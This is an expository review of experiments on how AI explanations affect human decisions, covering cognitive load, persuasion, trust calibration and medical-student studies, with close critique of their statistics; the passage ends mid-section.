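The educational psychologist John Sweller proposed *cognitive load theory* in 1988 to explain why solving problems can be a poor way to learn from them. The theory is based on the limited capacity of working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about and is commonly estimated to hold about four items. Cognitive load is the demand a task places on this capacity.

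Some of the mental load comes from the task. To judge a loan, an officer has to keep income, debts and missed payments in mind together. The rest comes from how the information is presented, for example when the officer has to match a chart's labels with entries on another page. When the total load exceeds what working memory can hold, the officer loses track of some information, which may include the fact that matters to the decision.

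An explanation can therefore reduce load by bringing the relevant facts together, or increase it by giving the officer more to read. To show that overload causes bad decisions, researchers would have to find that the explanation raises load, that decisions get worse, and that they get worse mainly for people with little mental capacity to spare. Most studies that mention overload show only that decisions got worse.

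### Visible formulas and missed errors

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model that added a fixed amount for each feature. Everyone saw the same apartments and the model's predictions. Some also saw the formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The model used either these two features or eight.

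People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model without seeing its formula. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had followed the predictions more closely.

The experiment ended with apartments chosen to expose the model's weakness. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model overpriced it because it gave bathrooms so much weight. People who saw the formula corrected this error less than people who did not. The result was the same in the second experiment, where prices were a tenth as high. In the third, people estimated every price before they saw the model's, and seeing the formula then made no difference to how well they corrected the error.

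In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who did not get this message, people who saw the formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price, as before. The formula made no significant difference among those who got the message. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the model's details overwhelmed people, who then overlooked the strange layout.

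They inferred this from the price estimates without measuring load, and the fourth experiment casts doubt on overload. That experiment used only the two-feature formula, which is not much to keep in mind. The formula may have drawn people's attention to bathrooms and floor area and away from the number of bedrooms, which it left out. It also gave a reason for the high price, and some people may have found that convincing. A message about the layout would help in either case.

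The results for the eight-feature formula are better evidence of overload. In the first two experiments, people who saw it were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, deviated most from them on ordinary apartments and made the largest errors in price. But the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the results. They also point out that the formula subtracted money for additional rooms, which people may have taken for a mistake and so trusted the model less.

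### A model of costly attention

The earlier comparison of solving, checking and accepting treated checking as all or nothing. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, in *Beyond the Black Box*, let the decision-maker choose how thoroughly to investigate. Their mathematical model makes these assumptions:

- On any given case, the AI is either reliable, and then always right, or unreliable, and then no better than a coin toss. The officer knows how often it is reliable but not whether it is reliable this time.
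- The explanation is an imperfect signal of whether the AI is reliable on this case. The *level of explainability* is the probability that the signal is correct. At 50% the explanation carries no information, and at 100% it settles the matter.
- After seeing the advice and the explanation, the officer can study the case further. Doing so costs effort in proportion to how much uncertainty it removes.

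The model measures uncertainty by *entropy*. For an officer who thinks the advice is correct with probability b, this is:

H(b) = −b ln b − (1 − b) ln(1 − b)

Entropy is highest when b is 50% and falls to zero at certainty. The best strategy is to investigate until the probability of one of the two answers reaches a threshold:

threshold = e^(1/λ) / (e^(1/λ) + 1)

Here λ is the effort of paying attention relative to the value of a correct decision. An officer with a λ of 0.455 stops at 90% certainty. If the advice and explanation already make the officer more certain than that, the officer decides at once.

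Suppose half of all applicants would repay, and the AI is reliable on 60% of cases. The AI is then right 80% of the time, because it also guesses correctly on half of the rest. The model's formulas give the following results for an officer with a 90% threshold. Both error rates are shares of all applications.

| Level of explainability | Correct decisions | Wrong advice accepted | Correct advice rejected | Effort (no explanation = 100) |
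|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 90.0% | 8.75% | 1.25% | 100 |
| 60% | 90.0% | 8.75% | 1.25% | 96 |
| 90% | 93.8% | 4.48% | 1.72% | 86 |
| 100% | 96.0% | 2.00% | 2.00% | 84 |

At the 60% level, the explanation moves the officer's confidence in the advice from 80% to either 85% or 75%. Both are below the threshold, so the officer investigates every case until 90% certain. Accuracy therefore stays at 90%, and the explanation only saves a little work.

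At the 90% level, the officer's confidence becomes either 97% or 57%. At 97%, the officer accepts the advice immediately and is right more often than after an ordinary investigation, so overreliance falls. At 57%, the officer investigates almost from scratch and is more likely to reject the advice. Some of these rejections are mistakes, partly because an unreliable AI is still right half the time. Underreliance therefore rises, but by less than overreliance falls.

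A better explanation can also create more work. Suppose an officer under time pressure settles for 70% certainty and uses an AI that is reliable in only 30% of cases. The advice alone makes the officer 65% certain, so little more investigation is needed. A perfect explanation would reveal that the advice is worthless in 70% of cases, and the officer would have to investigate those cases from scratch. By the model's formulas, average effort rises by 57%. *Beyond the Black Box* identifies this as the situation in which people most need explanations, because they are short of time, face a complex task and doubt the AI.

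This model cannot account for the apartment results, because in it an explanation never lowers accuracy. The officer takes in the explanation without effort, knows exactly how often it is correct, and spends effort only on studying the case. Boyacı and colleagues therefore describe people who ration their attention, but not people overloaded by the explanation itself. The model also assumes that explanations differ between reliable and unreliable advice. If a language model wrote equally good reasons for both, its explanations would be at the 50% level, where they have no effect.

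### People who skip the explanation

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people decide whether to follow an AI based on a general impression of its competence, rather than by examining each explanation as designers assume. They draw on *dual-process theory*, which distinguishes quick, habitual judgment from slow, deliberate reasoning. Medicine already uses *cognitive forcing functions*, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs, to interrupt quick judgment at the moment of decision.

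The researchers tested three such designs. One showed the AI's suggestion and explanation only if the participant clicked a button. Another asked for the participant's own answer first. A third made participants wait 30 seconds before seeing them. Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these added a note when the AI was uncertain.

The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals. For each meal they picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then chose a similar-tasting replacement with less. Each choice had about ten options. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

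| Outcome | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing designs helped people find the right ingredient more often when the AI was wrong, but people using these designs were still far less accurate on those meals than people without an AI. Overall accuracy did not improve. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient in about 67% of meals with forcing designs and 72% with ordinary ones, and that this difference cancelled most of the gain.

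These results fit the non-engagement account, but a general drop in reliance on the AI would produce much the same results. Participants who never clicked the button saw neither the suggestion nor the explanation, so they avoided the AI's errors without thinking harder about its reasons. The experiment had no advice-only condition, so the effect of the explanations is unknown.

If lack of effort is the problem, explanations should work better for people who like to think, a trait psychologists call *need for cognition* and measure with a questionnaire. Buçinca and colleagues split participants at the median score and concluded that forcing designs mainly benefited those with a high need for cognition. In that group, the share who got both choices right when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. In the other group it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

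A significant result in one group but not the other does not show that the groups differ. On the simpler measure, finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, both groups improved significantly and by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% in one group and from 9% to 26% in the other.

A later experiment, *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), found no such split among 288 people who each judged eight loan applications. People with a high and a low need for cognition did not differ significantly in accuracy or cognitive load, and both groups ranked the explanation as more important than the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy figures. Cau and Spano suggest that need for cognition may matter less as tasks become more complex.

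In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found more direct evidence that people skip explanations. Participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. In one case, the explanation contained a hidden instruction to pick the wrong answer. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed this instruction.

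These people had little reason to read that explanation, because the case was the easiest of the set and the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. Across all cases, people spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it did not. Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds. Difficult cases probably took longer, so this does not mean that reading explanations does harm, but many people could evidently do the task without reading them.

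Hospital professionals looked at the explanations they were given in one eye-tracking study. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 16 nurses and ward managers as they reviewed an AI's suggested changes to a shift plan. Each person judged six suggestions with short explanations, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without.

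With explanations, the median share of viewing time that people spent on the suggestions rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, and the share they spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Explanations hardly changed people's confidence or the number of suggestions they accepted (4.50 out of six with explanations and 4.44 without).

Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the explanations reduced the need to check the plan by eye. But people may equally have checked the plan less carefully than they should have. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities because the researchers did not score whether each suggestion was good. Part of the shift in attention is unsurprising, since the explanations put more text beside the suggestions. Still, a shift in attention from the case to the explanation could have made people miss the odd apartment layout in the price experiments, even if they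 were neither overloaded nor lazy.

### Measured load and the theory of autonomy depletion

Few experiments ask people how demanding they found the task. Buçinca and colleagues had participants rate its difficulty from 1 to 5. The average was 3.66 without an AI, 2.86 with the ordinary designs and 2.84 with the forcing designs. People found the forcing systems more complex, even though they rated the task about equally difficult with both kinds of design. Everyone who had the AI could also see explanations, so the ratings can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the advice.

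Cau and Spano compared four kinds of explanation and included a condition with AI advice but no explanation. The clearest effect on load conflicts with the overload account. Counterfactual explanations reduced load when the AI was right, even though people found them harder to understand. They also made people rely on the AI more in those cases and improved overall accuracy. Feature attributions did not raise accuracy above that of the other groups with AI help.

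A counterfactual might lower an officer's mental load by leaving less to work out or by leading the officer to stop thinking. The effect of AI confidence in the same experiment is ambiguous in the same way. When the AI was highly confident, people relied on it more and reported less load, which is what one would expect in either case.

In *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, Margondai and Mouloua (2026) propose that overload builds up over a working session. In their theory, explanations lead users to question their own judgment. This questioning uses up working memory and gradually reduces autonomy, which they define as the sense of control over one's decisions. Users whose autonomy falls too low disengage from the AI.

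The theory treats autonomy as a quantity that drifts up or down with random fluctuations. Its average growth rate depends on the amount of information, I, on a scale from 0 to 5:

growth rate = 0.10 − 0.05 × I − 0.01 × I²

Autonomy tends to grow when I is below about 1.5 and shrink when it is higher. When I is 4, the average user disengages after about 25 minutes, and each additional item of working-memory capacity delays this by about eight minutes. Margondai and Mouloua also expect decision quality to rise and then fall as the amount of information increases.

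These numbers come from simulated users, not from experiments with people. The equation for decision quality already contains the upside-down U, so reproducing it in a simulation shows only that the mathematics is consistent. The predictions about timing and working memory are specific enough to test, and the researchers have begun an experiment that measures both.

The theory's account of earlier evidence is less reliable. Margondai and Mouloua say the meal experiment found an upside-down U and that participants felt overwhelmed, and they set some of their parameters to match. But Buçinca and colleagues did not vary the amount of explanation and reported neither result. Their participants found the task easier with an AI and its explanations than without them. The experiment also only weakly supports the claim that delayed advice can improve accuracy, because the forcing designs improved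 accuracy only when the AI was wrong and left overall accuracy unchanged.

### Fit between explanation and task

*Cognitive fit* theory, which Iris Vessey proposed in 1991 in research on graphs and tables, holds that people solve problems better when the format of the information matches the kind of thinking the problem requires. For example, a graph suits someone who wants to spot a trend, and a table suits someone who needs an exact figure. When the format doesn't fit, people have to translate the information before they can reason with it, which may also add to their cognitive load.

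The theory predicts that written reasons for AI advice should help more with verbal problems than with visual ones. Cohen and colleagues found this pattern. A language model's rationales added nothing on the visual puzzles but raised accuracy on law-school questions from 48.5% to 72.5%. They suggest that a student has to convert a verbal account of a puzzle into spatial relations, whereas a law-school question and its rationale are both in words.

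Another result from the law-school experiment suggests that this is not the whole explanation. A third group saw rationales written by people, which were also in words, and scored only 55.5%. The language model's rationales must have had some other advantage, perhaps in length, clarity or quality of argument.

The two tasks also differed in many ways besides format. A recent model, ChatGPT-5, wrote the law-school rationales, while an older one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote those for the puzzles. The older model had trouble counting the shapes in some puzzles, so the researchers gave it the counts. Different students took part in the two experiments, with 20 in each group. Cohen and colleagues say they cannot isolate the contribution of any one factor.

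Their statistics for the law-school questions also need careful interpretation. Students who saw the language model's rationale accepted 89.2% of the AI's correct answers, compared with 62.5% for those who saw the answer alone. They also found the right answer to 47.5% of the questions the AI got wrong, compared with 27.5% without the rationale. Since the AI was right on six of the ten questions, 16 of the 24 percentage points gained in accuracy came from accepting its correct answers more often, and eight came from correcting its errors more often.

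The paper reports the same test result, H(3) = 22.30, for the differences between the four groups in both overall accuracy and error recovery. Two different outcomes would hardly ever give identical values, so one is probably a copying error. If students' answers varied only by chance around each group's average, the statistic would be about 24 for accuracy and about 7 for recovery, so the printed value probably belongs to accuracy. A value of 7 would fall just short of the usual cut-off for significance, 7.8. The gain in accuracy therefore looks solid, but the improvement in error recovery may be due to chance.

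A cleaner test of fit would present the same content in different formats. Spillner and colleagues came close to this in the experiment on student drop-outs, where they showed feature attributions as coloured highlights in the data table, as a bar chart or as a paragraph of text. People took 1.9 times as long over their final choice with highlights as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with the chart and 4.0 times as long with the text.

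Format also affected how often people changed their minds when the AI disagreed with them. Among people with no experience of AI, the odds of switching to the AI's answer were about five times as high with the chart as with no explanation, and six to seven times as high with the text. Highlights made no clear difference. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers tested the chart and the text in a later round, with a different AI. The estimates are also very imprecise, with the interval for the text running from 2 to 22.

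More switching did not mean better judgment. People without AI experience who read the text switched in 76.7% of cases where the AI was right and they had been wrong, but also in 73.3% of cases where the AI was wrong and they had been right.

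## Trust and the persuasive force of explanations

In the drop-out experiment, people who switched to the AI's answer after reading a paragraph of reasons may simply have found the reasons convincing, even when the AI was wrong.

*Trust calibration* is the match between how reliable a user thinks the AI is and how reliable it actually is. If an AI is right on 80% of loan applications, a loan officer who believes it is right about 80% of the time is well calibrated overall. But this belief does not help the officer identify the 20% of recommendations to reject. To do that, the officer has to trust the advice more when it is right and less when it is wrong, and designers hope that explanations will have this effect.

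Explanations can help people judge when to trust AI advice only if they are *diagnostic*, meaning that they look different when the advice is wrong. Suppose an AI advises an officer on 100 applications and gets 20 wrong. If its reasons sound convincing for 72 of the 80 correct recommendations and 9 of the 20 wrong ones, advice with convincing reasons is right 89% of the time (72 of 81), and the rest is right 42% of the time (8 of 19). The officer should trust the first group much more. But if the reasons sound convincing for 90% of both correct and wrong advice, advice with convincing reasons is right 80% of the time, the same as the AI's advice overall. An officer who still takes convincing reasons as a good sign will trust the AI too much in nearly every case.

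According to the persuasion account, this is what usually happens: an explanation makes people more likely to accept the advice, whatever its merit.

### Reasons without content

A reason can persuade people even when it tells them nothing new. In 1978 the psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz published an experiment in which someone asked people at a photocopier to let them go first. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% agreed if given no reason, and 94% agreed if the person claimed to be in a rush. The reason "because I have to make copies" worked almost as well, at 93%, although it applies to everyone who uses a photocopier. Psychologists call an empty reason like this *placebic*.

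When the request was to copy 20 pages, the empty reason no longer helped. It got 24% of people to agree, the same as giving no reason, while the real reason got 42%. People seem to have paid more attention to the reason when the favour was bigger.

In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues tested placebic explanations in a prototype AI that gave nutrition advice. People who saw these empty explanations reported about as much trust in the system as those who saw real ones. But the study had only 30 participants, split into three groups, and people who report trusting a system may not follow its bad advice. Lai and Tan's experiment is better evidence, because random highlighting in hotel reviews made people follow the classifier more often.

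A language model's rationale usually contains a discussion of the facts of the case, and that discussion may be good even when the conclusion is wrong.

### An experiment with medical students

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested such rationales on 257 medical students in Wuhan, China. Each student worked through 15 exam cases, for a total of 3,855 decisions. Each case described a patient and listed five drugs, one of which was right. GPT-4o's advice was right 73% of the time. The students had scored 62% on similar questions without help.

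For each case, students first divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs by how likely they thought each was to be right. Next, they predicted how much more concentrated their answer would become after the AI's advice, which showed how much they expected to learn from it. They then saw the advice and divided the points again. The payment rule rewarded honest percentages.

The experiment had a 2×2 design. The advice came either with or without a paragraph of medical reasoning, and it gave either a single recommended drug or the AI's two leading drugs with a probability for each, such as 70% and 30%. Each of the four groups had 64 or 65 students.

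The table shows the average probability that students gave to the right drug after seeing the advice, which is how the paper measures accuracy.

| | Advice only | Advice and explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

The 95% interval for the harm runs from −8.0 to −1.8. A second analysis, which allows for lasting differences between students, gives a gain of 6.0 and a harm of 4.4 (interval −8.6 to −0.3). The gain is therefore more certain than the harm.

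As in the accuracy identity, the net effect depends on how often the AI is right:

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 ≈ +3.3 points

The gain and the harm cancel when 6.3p = 4.9(1 − p), where p is the AI's accuracy, so the break-even accuracy is 4.9/11.2, or about 44%. If students reacted the same way to every AI, these explanations would lower students' accuracy only with an AI less accurate than that.

A general rise in agreement with the AI would produce the pattern that Khanna and colleagues call a paradox. It would also have helped these students on average. They averaged about 68% without explanations and 71% with them, while a student who put all 100 points on the AI's drug every time would have averaged 73%.

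Explanations mattered most when the AI contradicted a student's first choice. If the student had been right and the AI was wrong, the student's final probability for the right drug was 35.7% without an explanation and 21.3% with one. If the student had been wrong and the AI was right, the figures were 74.6% and 88.4%. When both were right, the explanation added less than a percentage point.

### A model of persuasion

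Khanna and colleagues explain these results with a model of how people revise their beliefs. It starts from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of evidence. If the recommended drug is right, the AI recommends it 73% of the time. If one of the other drugs is right, the AI recommends this one only 6.75% of the time, assuming that its errors are spread evenly over the four wrong drugs. The recommendation should therefore multiply the odds on that drug by 0.73/0.0675, or about 10.8. The model then adds a second multiplier for the explanation:

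new odds = old odds × 10.8 × e^(λq)

Here q is how good the explanation seems, from 0 to 1, and λ is how strongly the student responds to that impression. If explanations seem equally good for correct and wrong advice, q gives no information about whether the advice is correct. An ideal student would then ignore q, but real students in the model still respond to it.

If a student gives the recommended drug a 10% chance before seeing the advice, the advice alone should raise that chance to 55%. An explanation that doubles the odds would raise it further, to 71%. For a student who starts at 60%, the advice alone should raise the chance to 94%, and doubling the odds would add only three percentage points. The model thus fits the finding that explanations matter most when the AI contradicts the student.

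The researchers also worked backward with Bayes' rule to estimate how accurate each student seemed to think the AI was. When the advice was correct, students responded as if the AI were right 83.9% of the time without explanations and 88.2% with them. The second figure is 15.2 points too high, but explanations added only 4.3 of those points. When the advice was wrong, explanations raised the figure from 75.8% to 79.2%. Students trusted the AI too much even without explanations, and explanations raised their trust by similar amounts whether the AI was right or wrong.

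Khanna and colleagues go further and argue that explanations impaired discernment. Explanations increased the average change in students' percentages by nearly three times as much after wrong advice as after correct advice. However, wrong advice contradicts students' first choices more often, so they have more room to change. The implied gap in accuracy between correct and wrong advice was about eight points without explanations and nine with them, which does not show a loss of discernment.

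Explanations also made students more certain. The researchers measured certainty by adding the squares of the five probabilities, which gives 0.2 for someone with no idea and 1 for someone who is sure. When the advice was wrong, explanations raised the average from 0.840 to 0.886. A doctor who feels sure of the wrong drug may be less likely to order another test or ask a colleague.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that explanations for correct and wrong advice are equally good. Khanna and colleagues did not measure the quality of the explanations. They reason that it cannot differ because a language model writes from what it has observed and has no separate access to the truth. This does not follow, because the reader can also see the patient's file, and reasons for the wrong drug may fit it less well.

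They also expect the problem to grow as language models write better explanations. But better models usually make fewer mistakes too. If students reacted the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, the net gain from explanations would rise from 3.3 points to 5.2.

### Explanations with probabilities

Researchers often suggest showing an AI's uncertainty to protect against overreliance. Khanna and colleagues therefore expected explanations to do less harm when students also saw probabilities, but found that they did more harm. The table shows the average probability students gave to the right drug when the AI was wrong.

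| | One recommended drug | Two drugs with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 10.4% | 18.2% |
| Advice and explanation | 7.3% | 11.6% |
| Change | −3.1 points | −6.6 points |

They suggest that students remain unsure when they see only "70%", and that a paragraph of reasons for the leading drug then persuades them in favour of that drug.

The evidence for this is thin, because the paper's standard errors imply that chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between −3.1 and −6.6 more than a quarter of the time. Among students who received explanations, those who also saw probabilities still did better on wrong advice than those who saw a single drug. Seeing probabilities seems to have protected students from wrong advice, and explanations may have removed part of that protection. Some of the protection may have come from the second drug on the screen, which could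 be the right one when the first was wrong.

### Competence and confidence

Khanna and colleagues also divided the students by how accurate and how certain their first judgments were, splitting each measure at the median. The last column of the table combines the two effects for an AI that is right 73% of the time.

| First judgments | AI right | AI wrong | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and confident | +5.0 | −5.9 | +2.1 |
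| Accurate but unsure | +3.6 | −12.4 | −0.7 |
| Inaccurate but confident | +14.9 | −3.7 | +9.9 |
| Inaccurate and unsure | +4.8 | −3.0 | +2.7 |

(The paper prints +2.3 for the first group, but its own figures give +2.1.)

The researchers conclude that persuasive reasons overrode the justified doubts of capable but unsure students. These students did lose the most when the AI was wrong, but without explanations they gave the right drug 22.4% in those cases, while the two less accurate groups gave it only 8.6% and 10.6% and so could not have lost 12 points. The analysis was exploratory, and the difference in harm between more and less competent students could be due to chance. The evidence that confident students gained more from explanations of correct advice is stronger.

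Khanna and colleagues extrapolate from these results to medicine as a whole. Assuming 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year and a cost of $11,000 per error, they value explanations at $1.82 billion a year if all doctors receive them and $2.59 billion if only less competent doctors do. The experiment measured neither figure, and the calculation has two problems. A gain of 3.3 points on 500 million diagnoses, at $11,000 per error, comes to about $182 billion, a hundred times the printed amount. The second figure also uses the 4.7-point gain among the less competent students alone. They make up half of the sample, so the average gain over everyone would be about 2.3 points, less than the 3.3 points from giving explanations to all.

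### Criteria that are hard to check

Many decisions depend on opinion as well as fact. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied both kinds of judgment in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, an experiment on innovation proposals. In it, 228 evaluators (72 experts and 156 community volunteers) screened 48 real entries to a global health competition run by MIT Solve, a platform that funds social ventures. They decided whether each entry should advance to the next round, using some factual criteria and some that required personal judgment.

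GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each entry and named the criteria behind each recommended failure. The experiment compared evaluations made without AI, with only the recommendation, and with both the recommendation and a rationale. Each evaluator worked under two of these three conditions.

Evaluators with AI were nine percentage points more likely to fail an entry than those without it. Rationales made no significant difference to how often evaluators followed the AI when it recommended a pass, or a failure on factual grounds. When it recommended a failure on subjective grounds, evaluators followed it 12 percentage points more often if they saw a rationale. The results were similar for experts and volunteers.

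This fits both the persuasion account and the idea that people verify claims when they can. An evaluator can check a factual claim against the entry but has little to check a well-written opinion against.

Mouse-tracking data showed that when the AI recommended a failure on factual grounds, evaluators who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, especially if they saw the AI's rationale. The rationale may have given them something specific to dispute. But evaluators who already disagreed with the AI may have clicked more to look for support.

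In the conference paper on the same experiment, which covers 3,002 decisions, Lane and colleagues found that evaluators agreed more with the AI when its narrative was more persuasive and more consistent across the criteria. Both groups with AI made better decisions than evaluators without it, but adding rationales did not improve decisions further. There were also signs that rationales led evaluators to reject more of the unconventional entries with high potential. Quality is harder to establish here than on an exam, because it can be hard to tell how good an idea was even after someone has carried it out.

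### Stronger rhetoric

If explanations work by persuasion, more persuasive wording should make people follow the AI more. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* tests this directly. In the experiment, 320 people predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount, and learned the right answer each time. Some saw only GPT-4o's prediction. Others also saw an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

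The researchers had predicted that stronger persuasion would increase reliance and lower accuracy. Accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups (p = 0.44). Reliance did increase, but the increase was clearest with the neutral explanations (p = 0.03). The evidence was weaker for the mildly persuasive ones (p = 0.09), and the effect tapered off with the extremely persuasive ones, whose exaggerated and manipulative language may have put people off. The extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down considerably.

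The AI was right about 70% of the time, so agreeing with it more often should have raised accuracy slightly. Accuracy did not rise, and an exploratory analysis suggests this was because much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. The analysis also suggests that people were best at telling correct predictions from wrong ones when they saw no explanation.

This experiment supports the claim that reasons increase agreement, but it counts against the idea that forceful wording causes the increase, because a plain account of why the AI made its prediction had at least as much effect. However, a plain account also contains information. The experiment had no placebic explanations, which look like reasons but contain no information, so it can't separate the effect of the information from the effect of seeing any reason at all.

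### Trust and responsibility

An explanation might help people judge an AI's advice but also make them trust the AI too much, so that the two effects partly cancel. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in an experiment with 200 people. Participants judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000, and could change their answers after seeing the AI's. About half also saw feature attributions. The AI normally got 98% of such cars right, so the researchers altered its inputs so that it was wrong on half of the cars in the experiment.

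Participants then rated how transparent the AI was, how competent it was, and how responsible it was for the outcome. The researchers used *mediation analysis*, which divides the relationship between two variables into a direct path and paths through other variables. Their outcome variable was how often people gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one.

| Path from perceived transparency to these mistakes | Estimate |
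|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through holding the AI responsible | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency directly helps people avoid mistakes, but also leads them to trust the AI and shift responsibility onto it. Someone who feels less responsible for a decision has less reason to check it. The belief-updating model leaves out this motive.

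But only the explanations were randomly assigned. Participants rated the AI afterwards, so those who had often followed its advice may have rated it more highly to justify their choices. People who like AI in general may also find it transparent, trust it and follow it, without any of these causing the others. The direct benefit of transparency appears only after adjusting for trust and responsibility. Without that adjustment, people who found the AI more transparent made slightly more of these mistakes. Transparency and trust were so closely correlated (0.77) that estimates of their separate effects are fragile.

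The randomised comparison is more informative about explanations themselves. Seeing an explanation correlated at only 0.105 with giving up correct answers and 0.039 with correcting wrong ones, and with 200 people, neither correlation differs reliably from zero. The experiment therefore gives a plausible account of how explanations could both help and harm, but it does not show that they did either.

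### Arguments for and against

One possible remedy is to give people the case against the AI's answer as well as the case for it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using difficult questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high-school graduates who could follow an argument about science or mathematics but mostly could not solve the problems. Each participant saw eight AI answers, half of them correct, and judged whether each one was right.

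Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the answer, one saw an argument for it, and one saw arguments for and against it. The fourth saw the *reasoning trace*, the text the model generated before answering, and the fifth saw a summary of that trace.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
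| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |

Participants accepted wrong answers least often when they saw two-sided explanations. Palod and colleagues therefore recommend this kind and warn that the others create *false trust*, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But false trust was highest without explanations, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% with one-sided arguments, 41.9% with reasoning traces and 40.9% with two-sided explanations. The researchers attribute the high rate without explanations to participants' limited knowledge, but the results do not support the claim that explanations increased false trust.

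All four kinds of explanation improved discernment in this sample. Because the AI was right exactly half the time, simply agreeing with it more often could not have raised accuracy, so any real gain must have come from telling right answers from wrong ones. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the seven-point drop in how often people accepted them with two-sided explanations could easily be due to chance.

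People also accepted fewer correct answers with two-sided explanations than with one-sided ones. At the rates in the table, two-sided explanations give higher accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 64% of the time. With a more accurate AI, the additional doubt would cause more errors than it prevented. The format also matters, since accuracy did not improve when Bansal and colleagues highlighted the words in beer and book reviews that supported each possible answer.

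In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a more radical change, which he calls *evaluative AI*. The AI would give evidence for and against the options a person is considering, without recommending one. If a loan officer were inclined to reject the bakery owner, he could ask for the evidence on both sides. The software might cite the two missed payments as a reason to reject her and the eight years in business as a reason not to.

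If the software showed evidence without a recommendation, the officer would have to weigh the evidence and could not just accept a recommendation without much thought. However, the software's selection of evidence could still persuade the officer. The officer would also lose the benefit of following an AI that is more accurate than people.

### When written reasons expose errors

An explanation that only persuades should make people accept more wrong advice. In some experiments, written reasons seem to have made people accept less of it. Examples are the self-contradictory explanations of Kim and colleagues and the law-school rationales of Cohen and colleagues, though the Cohen result may be due to chance. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, reasoning traces raised acceptance of correct answers by about 15 points without raising acceptance of wrong ones.

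These cases are compatible with the persuasion account if the reasons for wrong answers were visibly worse. Palod and colleagues' data allow a rough check, because participants said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the reasoning trace helpful and 35.6% when they did not. The published rates imply that the AI was right on about 55% of the problems with traces rated helpful and 44% of those with traces rated unhelpful. For one-sided arguments, the implied figures were about 51% and 47%.

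An unhelpful trace was therefore a modest sign that the answer was wrong, while the apparent quality of a one-sided argument was almost no help in judging the answer. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they are what one would expect if a separate model can write a good argument for almost any answer. Participants nevertheless rated the one-sided arguments helpful 83% of the time and the traces only 57%. Designers who choose explanations by how helpful users find them may end up with the ones that make errors hardest to notice.

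Even where the traces were of some use in judging the AI's accuracy, participants reacted to them far too strongly. Their acceptance rate differed by 51 percentage points between helpful and unhelpful traces, while the AI's accuracy differed by only about 11.

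## Users' knowledge and their mental models of the AI

Suppose an AI's explanation shows two loan officers that missed payments pushed it towards rejecting a bakery owner's application. The first officer knows that seasonal businesses often pay late in winter and suspects a mistake. The second doesn't know this and sees a good reason to refuse the loan.

Some researchers think that explanations generally improve a decision only when the user can connect them to something they already believe. A user's *mental model* consists of their working beliefs about how the task works and where the AI tends to err. If the theory is right, the same explanation can help one person, mislead another and make no difference to a third.

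### Three kinds of belief

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud while they used AI advice. Participants drew on three kinds of belief when they overrode the AI.

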